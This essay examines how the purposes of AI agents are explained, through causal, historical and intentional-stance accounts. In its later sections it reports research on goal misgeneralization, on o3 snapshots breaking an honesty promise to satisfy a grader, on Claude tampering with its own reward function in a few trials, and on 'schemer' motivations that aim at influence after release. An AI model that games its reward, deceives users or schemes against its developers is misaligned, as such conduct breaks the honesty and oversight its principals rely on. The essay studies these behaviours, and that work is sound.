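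The philosopher Jonathan Bennett found a more useful idea in Taylor's book, which he called an "instrumental property". Something has this property, roughly, when it is placed so that a certain movement would have a certain result. A cat has one if jumping onto the table would get it to the food. The cat has the property before it jumps, so its behaviour can depend on the property without any influence from the future. But this dependence looks causal, so Bennett's version may help Taylor's opponents more than Taylor.

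G. H. von Wright's *Explanation and Understanding* (1971) describes a pattern of reasoning called the practical syllogism. A person intends to bring about P and believes that this is impossible without doing A, so the person sets out to do A. Von Wright thought this pattern explains human actions in the way that general laws explain physical events. Raatikainen's *Explanation and Understanding Revisited* gives von Wright's two main reasons for denying that the intention causes the action. First, he assumed that causal explanations need general laws, and he thought no such laws connect intentions with actions. Second, he thought causes and effects must be logically independent, but that intentions and actions are not, because one can't establish what someone intended without establishing what they were doing, or the other way round.

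Raatikainen rejects both reasons. If a king declares war because he believes a neighbour is about to invade, and would not have done so otherwise, his belief is a cause of the war even if no law connects such beliefs with wars. The argument from logical independence confuses events with descriptions of them, as Davidson had already pointed out. A sunburn is by definition a burn caused by the sun, but the burn and the exposure to the sun are still separate events. *G. H. von Wright on Explanation and Understanding* (1990) goes further and argues that the practical syllogism is itself a causal principle.

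### Deviant causal chains

The best argument for the non-causal view comes from an example that Davidson himself published in 1973, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slacken and the rope slips. His belief and desire caused the movement they favour, but he did not loosen his hold in order to get rid of the weight, or even intentionally.

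In what philosophers call a deviant causal chain, a suitable reason causes a movement, but the movement isn't an action done for that reason. Causal theories therefore add that the reason must cause the movement "in the right way", which is hard to define without mentioning purposes.

The same thing could happen in a machine. Suppose a car's planner works out that changing lanes would save time, and the computation overheats a circuit, which makes the steering motor jerk the car into the next lane. The estimate of saved time came before the lane change and caused it, and the car does arrive sooner. But "to get there sooner" is the wrong explanation, because the car changed lanes through a fault. The causal view therefore needs a further condition, beyond a representation of expected reward coming before the action and causing it.

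Defenders of the causal view have proposed several solutions. Alfred Mele imagines agents whose brains block any command to the muscles that comes from nervousness instead of directly from an intention. Löhrer replies that this excludes too much, since people in a competition or an exam may do their best only because they are nervous, yet still act intentionally. McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, argues that the well-known examples break a rule of proportionality, which roughly requires a cause to be neither too specific nor too general for its effect. Keil (2007), in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, thinks the problem affects every theory that uses a causal connection to define or explain action. Davidson also doubted that anyone could spell out "the right way".

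A more promising repair requires the movement to be sensitive to the circumstances. A climber who lets go on purpose would move his hands differently if the rope were sticky, and would try something else if he noticed that a safety latch held the rope to his hips. The frightened climber's hands would slacken regardless. A working planner would abandon the lane change if the gap closed, while an overheated circuit would not. This repair handles both cases, but it identifies purposive behaviour by how the behaviour would have varied with what it could achieve, much as Sehon does. The two sides can agree on the test and still disagree about whether the facts it reveals are causal.

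### Two reasons and one action

Davidson's 1963 paper contains the main argument against the non-causal view. Suppose that Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and goes to Gus the barber, where he believes he can get both. Either desire would justify the trip, but he goes only for the haircut. Davidson argues that this is true because the desire for a haircut caused the trip and the desire for soda did not. In his words, "the agent performed the action because he had the reason". An account that only shows the trip to be sensible can't distinguish the two reasons.

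Sehon replies that the difference lies in what the agent would have done in slightly different circumstances. Larry went for the haircut if he would have gone even if Gus had run out of soda, but not if Gus had been too busy to cut hair. Löhrer and Sehon give the example of Mary, who eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. She ate it for her health if she would have eaten it without the good taste but not without the health benefit. Kietzmann (2022) offers another reply in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, arguing that Anscombe and von Wright had their own way of drawing the distinction, and that Davidson's account of how we interpret people does not use his causal claim.

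Sehon's test is easy to run on a simulated car and does not require looking inside the planner. Suppose the car changes lanes, which both saves time and avoids a rough patch of road. We can simulate some drives in which the next lane is fast but rough, and others in which it is smooth but slow. If the car changes lanes only when the next lane is fast, that is good evidence that it made the original change to save time.

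But the reply may bring causes back in. Löhrer's list of counterfactuals that should hold for someone who goes to a café to meet friends includes these two: if meeting them had required going to the cinema, the person would have gone to the cinema, and without the goal of meeting them, the person would not have gone to the café. The second has the form that the counterfactual theory uses to define causation, with the goal as the cause. If that theory is correct, Sehon's side has conceded Davidson's point in replying to him.

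One reply is to deny that this kind of dependence is enough for causation. According to Stoutland, Sehon assumes that causal explanations need universal laws, an assumption that Raatikainen thinks almost all philosophers of science have given up. The Stanford Encyclopedia's older entry describes a different reply, from Brian McLaughlin. If someone does F in order to G, doing F is all or part of their trying to G. Since nothing causes itself or its own parts, citing the attempt redescribes the action without giving a cause. This is plausible for a person in the middle of trying to do something, but less so for a car whose designers fixed how it scores journeys long before the drive, since the scoring is clearly separate from any particular lane change.

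The counterfactuals can also point to the wrong purpose. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Free Will and Action Explanation*, a review of a later book by Sehon, describes Joe, who turns up his radio either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. If he would have turned it up even with his wife out, this suggests that he was trying to scare the cat. But he may have done it to annoy her, and have been ready to scare the cat instead if she was away. This is the problem of preemption again, with a backup goal instead of a backup cause. What Joe would have done is evidence about his purpose, but his purpose can't consist in it. Sehon seems to accept this, since he says that the counterfactuals are "grounded in the teleological facts", which need no further basis.

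A second case from the review concerns the route from intention to movement. Norm intends to climb a ladder to fetch his hat. Martians read his mind, paralyse him and use electrical jolts to move his muscles just as he would have moved them, ready to hand back control if he starts to change his mind. Norm's movements fit his goals and would have changed with his plans, as they normally do. Sehon accepts that Norm is acting. The reviewer thinks he isn't, and this seems right to anyone who thinks the Martians are the ones climbing the ladder. If Norm isn't acting, the only thing missing is the normal causal route from his intention to his limbs.

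Löhrer argues that the causal view has no practical advantage. Nobody can look into someone's brain and watch a desire produce a movement, so a causalist who wants to know why Joe turned up the radio has to ask the same counterfactual questions. This reply is fair for people but weaker for a machine whose scoring an engineer can read and change. If two considerations favour a lane change and only one enters the planner's calculation, the engineer can find out which. Sehon would have to treat the car's purpose as a basic fact, whereas a causalist can explain what it consists in.

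Causation alone may still not be enough. Abraham Roth suggests that an explanation can cite both a cause and a goal without reducing one to the other. If an organism does something because it needs water, the need may trigger the behaviour, and meeting that need may be the behaviour's goal. Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, treats explanation by purpose as the basic kind, but holds that an action comes from a causal process that adapts its results to what is rational. This account fits a planner well. It also explains why the overheated circuit doesn't count, because the circuit caused the lane change but did not adapt it to anything.

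### Whose purpose does a machine serve?

Sehon does not apply his account to everything that appears to pursue a goal. He thinks a causal explanation fully accounts for a heat-seeking missile turning towards its target, and he says the same of a wasp's behaviour. He treats a cat differently because its behaviour is richer and because being fed or let outside is good from the cat's point of view. By this standard, a self-driving car probably belongs with the missile, so "to get there sooner" can explain its lane change without citing a cause only if the purpose is someone else's.

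Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that the ends of AI systems belong to other people. Aristotle distinguished natural things, which have their own principle of change, from artefacts, which do not. An oak grows and reproduces by nature, but a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use beds for that. Fourie thinks that reward functions are like the purpose of the bed, because people impose them through design, training and use. On this view, an explanation by the car's "own" reward is derivative, since it is true only because somebody wanted the car to behave that way.

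The people who build, run and use an agent may each impose a different end on it. The engineers of a robotaxi might reward short journeys, while the operating company wants more fares per hour and the passenger wants to catch a train. A quick lane change serves all three ends. But if the passenger feels sick and would prefer a gentle ride, explaining the lane change as "to get us there sooner" gives the engineers' purpose and misstates the passenger's.

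Fourie also uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity to explain goals that nobody specified. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams. Similarly, if people give an AI system a long-term end and limited resources, it may have to acquire more resources. That end then explains why the system acquires them, even if the people who gave it the end didn't want this result.

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reaches a similar conclusion from questions about responsibility. In Popa's main example, an app that monitors mental health gets ambiguous information and overestimates the user's risk of self-harm. The software's workings can't fully explain this choice; it makes sense because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. Popa accepts that AI systems can have a minimal kind of agency and set their own goals, but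 considers these sub-goals of the goals humans set. If the app fails, responsibility lies with its designers and perhaps with the professionals who recommended it.

The opposing view is that a machine's goals can be its own wherever they came from. Popa discusses Floridi and Sanders, who define an agent by its ability to interact with its environment, operate by itself and learn, without mentioning its designers' goals. Andreas Matthias argues that a learning machine's behaviour may come to depend more on its surroundings than on its original program, and that its makers may then lack the control they would need to be responsible for it.

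The origin of a goal also doesn't determine whose goal it is. In another of Mele's cases, described in the review of Sehon's book, a dean wants a philosopher called Beth to produce more. Neurologists secretly give her the values of a harder-working colleague, and on her first day afterwards she works for fourteen hours. Beth has these values because of the dean's purpose, but they are now her own. She fully endorses them on reflection, and they explain why she works. Mele concludes that she is not responsible for working so hard, which is compatible with her own values explaining her work. Popa could therefore be right about who is responsible for the app, even if the app's own objective explains its output.

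The hardest cases for Fourie and Popa are goals that nobody imposed. Fourie mentions goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent competently pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Suppose a car learns to drive in a town where the left lane is always faster. In another town, where the left lane is slower, it still keeps left and steers skilfully round obstacles to stay there. Its makers didn't want this, and keeping left isn't a sub-goal of anything they did want, so if it is a purpose at all, it is the car's own. Fourie's account would probably treat it as an accidental result of training in one place and driving in another. But the car adjusts its steering to stay in the left lane, and that is the kind of sensitivity that separates letting go of a rope on purpose from letting it slip.

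## The view that past reward, not future reward, does the explaining

A car that learned to keep left in a town where the left lane was faster may gain nothing by keeping left today. It keeps left because doing so was rewarded in the past. Some philosophers think that this kind of history gives behaviour a purpose. On this view, an agent acts for the sake of a goal if such behaviour has achieved the goal before and persists for that reason, even if the agent does not represent the goal. The explanation is etiological because it cites the history that led to the behaviour.

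### Wright's analysis

The philosopher Larry Wright gave the best-known analysis of this kind in *Teleological Explanations* (1976). A system does B for the sake of G if and only if:

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, attributes the same two conditions to Taylor's 1964 book. The second condition rules out side effects such as tyre wear. The word "tends" allows for particular lane changes that save no time. This fits Pruss's tentative suggestion that purposes usually concern types of outcome rather than particular outcomes.

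Natural selection is one way a tendency can make something happen. Animals whose kidneys filtered blood well left more offspring that inherited those kidneys, so today's kidneys exist because earlier ones filtered blood. Learning does something similar within a single life. A hungry rat presses a lever by accident, food arrives, and the rat presses more often. Its tenth press occurs because earlier presses produced food.

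B. F. Skinner's essay "Selection by Consequences" (1981) treats natural selection and learning as two levels of one causal process, with the evolution of cultural practices as a third. Skinner wanted to replace talk of purposes with an account of this process, whereas Wright used the same sort of history to explain what a purpose is. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh had already introduced the word "teleonomic" in 1958 for behaviour that looks purposive but needs no influence from the future. Ernst Mayr later reserved it for processes that owe their goal-directedness to a program, such as the one in an animal's genes. A trained policy fits Mayr's definition well, with the network's weights as the program.

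Wright's analysis fits people less well. Nissen (2022), in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, objects that intentional human action does not have the causal history that Wright requires. Someone who has never found treasure anywhere can dig for it in a garden where there is none. The purpose of the digging is plainly to find treasure, even though the digging doesn't tend to produce treasure and no past success explains it.

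### What a training update leaves behind

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in response to reward, fit the analysis much better. Suppose a car can change lanes or stay, and its policy gives each action a score, $h_C$ and $h_S$. The probability of changing lanes is

$$p_C = \frac{e^{h_C}}{e^{h_C}+e^{h_S}}$$

Both scores start at 0, so $p_C = 0.5$. The car changes lanes and collects a return $R$ of 14, when the average return $b$ from this situation has been 10. The simplest update is

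$$\Delta h_C = \alpha(R-b)(1-p_C), \qquad \Delta h_S = -\alpha(R-b)\,p_S$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $p_S$ is the probability of staying. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the scores become 0.2 and −0.2, and the probability of changing lanes rises to about 0.60. If the average had been 16, the same return of 14 would have lowered it to about 0.45. An action becomes more probable only when its return beats the average.

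The update leaves two numbers, 0.2 and −0.2, and neither is a prediction of reward. A return of 104 against an average of 100 would have produced the same two numbers. In a real network the change is spread over many weights, but the algorithm still uses the reward and then discards it. Engineers could delete the reward function after training and the car would drive as before. So "it expected to save time" may be false of this car, even though lane changes in traffic like this were followed by above-average reward. But a network can learn to plan even if nobody built a planner into it, so the update rule alone doesn't show that the car had no such expectation.

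### Agents that predict reward

The explanation "because it expected a quicker journey" is literally true of a planner like IGP2, as in the causal view, and it requires no past reward. Such a car could change lanes to save time on its first drive, before it had received any reward. Its designers may have chosen a planner because planners had worked before, but that history explains why the car has a planner, not why it chose the left lane on this road. The etiological view therefore can't fully explain purposive behaviour in machines.

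Agents with a learned value function fall in between. The value function $V$ is the agent's representation of expected future reward. In the temporal-difference rule that de Font Reaulx presents in slides on reinforcement learning and motivation, the agent corrects it by the error

$$\delta = [r + V(s')] - V(s)$$

Suppose the car predicts a future reward of 10 from its position $s$. It changes lanes, receives a reward $r$ of 1, and predicts 12 more from its new position $s'$. The error is $1 + 12 - 10 = 3$, so the car raises its estimate for $s$. If it chooses actions by comparing such estimates, it acts on an expectation that summarizes past reward. Both explanations are then true, at different points in the causal chain.

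An agent can also estimate reward without acting on the estimate. In actor-critic methods, only the policy (the actor) chooses actions, and what it learns can differ from what the value function (the critic) learns.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with the video game CoinRun. The agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, the same failure as the car's habit of keeping left.

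*CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, only slightly more often than a baseline agent (55.50%). The trained agent kept running to the right after it passed the coin, and its small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues then compared the critic's estimates on 950 images, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so an agent acting on those values would have stopped there. The agent instead ran through the wall all 114 times it got that far. It would therefore be false to say that the agent kept running because it expected more reward, even though it had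 an estimate of future reward.

The training reward only partly explains the agent's behaviour. "To get the coin" predicted that behaviour perfectly well until the coin moved. "Running right used to be followed by reward" remains true afterwards, but it is incomplete. Running right, heading for the wall and heading for the coin all earned the same reward in training, so the reward can't explain why the agent learned to run right rather than do one of the others. Explaining that requires knowing which patterns the network learns most easily.

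The case is awkward for etiological theories of purpose. Touching the coin produced the reward, and the wall contributed nothing. So by Wright's second condition, running right during training was for the sake of the coin, much as the heart beats to pump blood and not to make a sound. *Explanation in Biopsychology* (Millikan 2021) uses a notion of function that depends on evolutionary history rather than current dispositions. If one extends that notion to training, the behaviour keeps its old function after the coin moves but fails to perform it. This is a coherent way to describe what the habit was selected for, but it is a poor guide to where the agent will go next, which people who ask about an agent's goal usually also want to know.

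More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure, then trained an agent with coins spread over the last fifth of the level, and it learned to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains, with a proof, why rare exceptions may not be enough. If one training level in a thousand has a misplaced coin, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of its expected reward, so correcting it would barely raise the reward that ordinary training maximizes. The paper instead proposes training to minimize worst-case regret, the largest shortfall from the best achievable score in any level. The misplaced coin then counts in full however rare it is, and the paper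 proves that policies approximately optimal by this standard resist goal misgeneralization.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, often switching to a second object halfway through. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly coherent. Among the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Features of the first goal also kept some of their value to the agents after the second stage of training, when those features no longer brought any reward.

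In Brown and Young's model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises those values until the goal object reaches a fixed total. In a simplified case, all features are equally easy to learn and start at 0, and the total is 2. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. A red ring then starts at 1 because "red" already has value, and training splits the missing 1 equally, leaving "red" at 1.5 and "ring" at 0.5. The agent now values a red cross at 2.5 and a red ring at 2. When it reaches one of the two, it would pick the cross about 62% of the time, although the ring was its most recent goal.

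The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others, since shape usually mattered more than colour. It was fitted only to agents with one stage of training, but it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that considered only the last stage did worse. This is good evidence that an agent's reward history, including rewards from before its last stage of training, explains its present goals. The order of the stages mattered less than one might expect, since a version that ignored it did almost as well as the full model. These results come from small networks in mazes, with one random seed per agent.

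### Is reward what a trained agent pursues?

The best-known general argument about reward and goals is Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and those were probably about rubbish. If a robot that cares about rubbish later learns what the button does, it has no reason to press it, because that would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, which doesn't get rubbish into bins. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", but it doesn't automatically become something the agent wants.

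Turner argues that even if training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Evolution likewise selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness itself.

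A better reply is that the argument may not apply to all algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) reports the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. An obvious example is an agent that searches for the action with the highest predicted reward. In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment.

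Language models learn about rewards and graders from text before their reinforcement learning begins. This is a problem for Turner's argument that an agent has no thoughts about reward early in training, and so none to strengthen. In a December 2025 follow-up, Turner withdrew that argument and considered reward-seeking more likely than before, but still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it spontaneously. Turner also denied that "reward hacking" refutes the essay. A model that hardcodes the answers to unit tests is exploiting a badly specified task, which doesn't show that it seeks the reward signal itself. In one Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude towards changing its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner conceded that nobody knew how to test reliably why a model acts as it does, since different motives can produce identical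 behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The researchers train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learns that the grader rewards a certain behaviour while the developer prefers the opposite, and the other learns the reverse. If each copy then favours the behaviour it believes the grader rewards, the copies' behaviour depends on that belief.

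The test needs the contrast with the developer. In an earlier version, the documents described only one authority, and models that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership inferred that the leadership would agree with, for example, EU law. When the documents described two opposed authorities, the test correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please on short Python tasks.

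The team applied the test to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish the job.

| Snapshot | Promises broken when the grader is said to reward completion | Promises broken when the grader is said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
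| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, even on whether to use single or double quotation marks. Their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

So a present belief about what will be rewarded can drive the behaviour of a system that nobody designed as a planner. This doesn't settle Turner's prediction, which concerns a model that would choose reward over completing the task and would try to influence the reward signal. In this test, the model could satisfy the grader by completing the task. The test also doesn't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. But the result is evidence against always explaining language models' behaviour by past reward alone.

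Evidence from inside a model points to the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of graders, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. A comment on the study's LessWrong version quotes Anthropic's caveat that the effects were mainly on superficial habits of style and presentation.

### The behavioural selection model

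If reward can produce both agents that seek it and agents that don't, we need a way to predict what a given training process will produce. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, December 2025) proposes a framework for this. Its basic unit is a "cognitive pattern", a computation inside the AI that influences its actions. Training selects a pattern to the extent that the pattern causes behaviour that leads to the pattern being selected. The framework thus uses something close to Wright's second condition to make predictions.

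To apply the model, one draws a graph of what an action can cause. In their example, a coding agent earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a second model that scores its work, and higher reward gives the responsible patterns more influence after release. Three kinds of motivation do equally well:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something else closely tied to being selected.
- Schemers want some long-term result, and seek influence after release as a means to it.
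- A "kludge" is a mixture of narrower drives, such as passing tests and flattering users, that together earn the maximum reward.

The developers' intended motivation may do worse than all three. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that writes correct code earns less reward than one that also passes the wrong tests.

Reward history alone is therefore not enough to determine which motivation an agent has. Mallen and Shlegeris also appeal to implicit priors, such as the habits a language model brings from its earlier training on text and a possible bias towards simpler or faster computations. They also expect developers to inspect models and retrain them, which changes what gets selected. For instance, developers might credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal its motivation, but an agent that wanted influence after release would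 refuse.

In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen (2026) stresses that motives which produce the same behaviour in training can lead to radically different behaviour after release. Mallen also says the model has a large omission, because an AI might reflect on its motivations and change them, which could matter more than selection. The original post concedes that the model would help little if each step of training depended heavily on the steps before. Brown and Young's results are mildly encouraging on that point, since the order of training had a real but fairly small effect.

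### Does history explain today's action?

The main objection to the etiological view is that selection explains why an agent has a disposition, not why the agent acted on it on a particular occasion. Biologists make a related distinction between the evolutionary and the immediate causes of behaviour.

An example from the philosopher Elliott Sober seems to strengthen the objection, but it does not fit policy-gradient training. In the example, a school admits only children who can already read. The admission test explains why everyone in the classroom can read, but not why any particular child can. Natural selection may likewise explain which animals there are without explaining why any one of them has its traits. Policy-gradient training repeatedly changes the same network instead of choosing among finished ones, so the rewards explain why this particular car tends to change lanes, just as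 reading lessons explain why a particular child can read.

A second version of the objection is that the weights make the history redundant. If engineers copy a trained network into a new car, the copy drives identically although it has never received a reward. But a cause that acts through something later is still a cause. The braking of the vehicle ahead affects the planner only through the camera image, and it still explains the lane change. The copy has a history too, since rewards shaped the network its weights came from.

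An agent's training history can't explain why it acts differently at two moments if that history is the same at both. If the CoinRun agent jumps now and not a second earlier, the explanation has to be something like an obstacle in its path. But training can explain why the agent ran past the coin instead of stopping for it, because an agent trained with coins in varied places would have gone for the coin.

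The o3 experiment directly tests this division of labour. The two late copies had received the same rewards, since training on the documents used none, yet one broke its promise 87% of the time and the other 9%. Past reward can't account for that difference, but their beliefs about the grader can. The same pair of beliefs shifted behaviour by 16 percentage points in the early snapshot and 78 in the late one, and the difference between the snapshots is further reinforcement learning. Past reward therefore probably explains why the late model was so sensitive to what it believed about the grader, while the belief itself explains why it broke the promise.

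## Whether a goal is inside the agent or in our description of it

The evidence that the late o3 model was trying to satisfy its grader came from its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs and counted its broken promises, without finding a goal in the network. On one view, behavioural evidence can be enough, because having a goal just means behaving as the goal predicts. On a rival view, good predictions are only a clue, and an explanation has to identify the parts of the agent that produce the action.

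### The intentional stance

The first view comes from Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to predict what a system will do. We can apply the laws of physics to its parts. We can assume that it works as its designers intended, as we do when we rely on an alarm clock. Or we can take the intentional stance, treating the system as having beliefs and goals and acting sensibly on them. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) quotes Dennett's criterion that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system.

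The stance is most useful when circumstances change. If a woman drives the same way to the station every morning, her past turns predict tomorrow's as well as her goal does. If the road closes, her past turns no longer help, but anyone who knows where she is going can predict that she will take another road. The same prediction holds if a taxi driver or a self-driving car takes her, although a brain, a planner and a trained network have few parts in common. Goal explanations therefore hold across many changes of circumstance and mechanism, which for Dennett makes a goal real enough.

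Psychologists use a similar test on animals. A rat learns to find water at one place in a maze, and the experimenters then move the water. Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that psychologists count it as evidence of a goal if the rat soon stops going to the old place, and as evidence of habit if it doesn't. Abel and Ho take the test to reveal a representation inside the rat that combines with new knowledge to guide behaviour.

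List also takes the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system really is an agent, much as the success of physics is evidence that gravity exists. List adds that a goal or intention can be a better candidate for the cause of an action than any precise brain state. When someone raises an arm to vote "yes", for example, the arm would have stayed down without that intention, but the same intention would have raised it even if some neurons had fired differently. So the intention, rather than the exact pattern of firing, made the difference to whether the arm went up.

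Researchers can treat a machine as having desires even when they cannot inspect its code. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) record what an agent does in each kind of situation, propose desires it might have, such as delivering soup, and compute how strongly its behaviour supports each one. If no desire fits in some situations, either the list of desires is incomplete or the agent is behaving irrationally. Researchers have to decide how to describe the situations and which desires to test. Simpler descriptions tend to be easier to understand but less reliable.

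### Measuring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing uniformly among its options.

Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right and observes which side the cheese is on. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1. A mouse that wants cheese may still make mistakes, so the hypothesis has to allow for different levels of competence. For each level, MEG uses the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids any further assumptions about the mouse. For a single choice, this policy gives action $a$ the probability

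$$\pi_\beta(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a')}}$$

where $U(a)$ is the utility of the action and $\beta$ is how consistently the mouse acts on the goal. At $\beta = 0$ the mouse chooses at random, and at high values it almost always heads for the cheese.

Suppose the mouse takes the cheese arm 90% of the time. The value of $\beta$ that predicts it best is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9$, or about 1.1, which gives the cheese arm a probability of 0.9. MEG is the average log-probability of the mouse's choices under this prediction, minus their log-probability under a uniform guess:

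$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.37$$

The unit is the nat, which is like the bit but uses natural logarithms.

| How often the mouse takes the cheese arm | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the position of the cheese predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

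Scores also depend on how easily an agent could achieve the goal by accident. In a small grid world, the team computed the best policy for goal areas of different sizes. As the area grew, the policy's score for that goal fell. Many ways of moving lead to a large target, so reaching it is weak evidence that the agent aimed for it.

MEG has two limits. First, someone has to choose which outcomes the goal may concern. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions, so measuring how far a language model aims at the text it produces would be pointless. Second, the score applies only to the circumstances in which it was measured. On CoinRun's training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end wall would have predicted the agent's behaviour about equally well. MEG captures the predictive part of Dennett's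 idea, but not the robustness that made the driver's goal worth citing. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that tests in changed circumstances might separate true goals from spurious ones.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds such changes into a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome, whatever the agent does, would remove its reason to act. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still want to start it if Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

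Ward and colleagues give one version of the definition that uses the agent's own beliefs and utilities, and another that uses only how its behaviour adapts. They prove that the two agree if the agent is robustly optimal and adapts only to gain utility. An observer would hardly need to look inside such an agent. But real agents make mistakes, and an observer who sees only the behaviour may not know whether a mistake reflects a false belief or a different goal.

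### Finding plans inside a network

The rival view has roots in the philosophy of biology. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued that biologists typically explain something by describing the parts and activities that together produce it. For example, biologists explain how one nerve cell signals to another by describing how the first releases chemicals that bind to the second. This explanation is constitutive because it cites the parts and organisation that make up the process while it happens. Some later philosophers concluded that a model which predicts without describing the mechanism explains nothing. By that standard, a MEG score only summarises the mouse's behaviour. In *Mechanistic and ecological explanations in agent-based models of cognition* (2004), Noble and de Pinedo reject such a strict standard for artificial agents. They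 argue that explanations at the level of the whole agent need not assume inner representations, and that mechanistic explanations cannot stand alone.

Some of the best evidence about goals and inner workings comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A bad push can make a level unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network with no built-in model of the game and investigated whether it had learned to plan anyway.

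They guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either fact can also be that this never happens. They then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read these facts from the network's activations at the corresponding position. The smaller probes had only 160 adjustable numbers each, so they were unlikely to be solving the puzzle themselves, and they did far better than probes given the board instead of the activations.

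Together, the decoded facts formed routes linking boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate.

A probe can read information that a network never uses, so the team also tried to change the plans. They made 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally takes the short route. For each square they wanted to change, they took the activations $g$ and added the probe's vector $w_k$ for the fact they wanted to insert:

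$$g' = g + w_k$$

They inserted "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The ranges below cover the network's three layers.

| Route changed | Success with the probes' vectors | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | 90–99% | 28–34% |
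| A box's | 56–81% | 4–32% |

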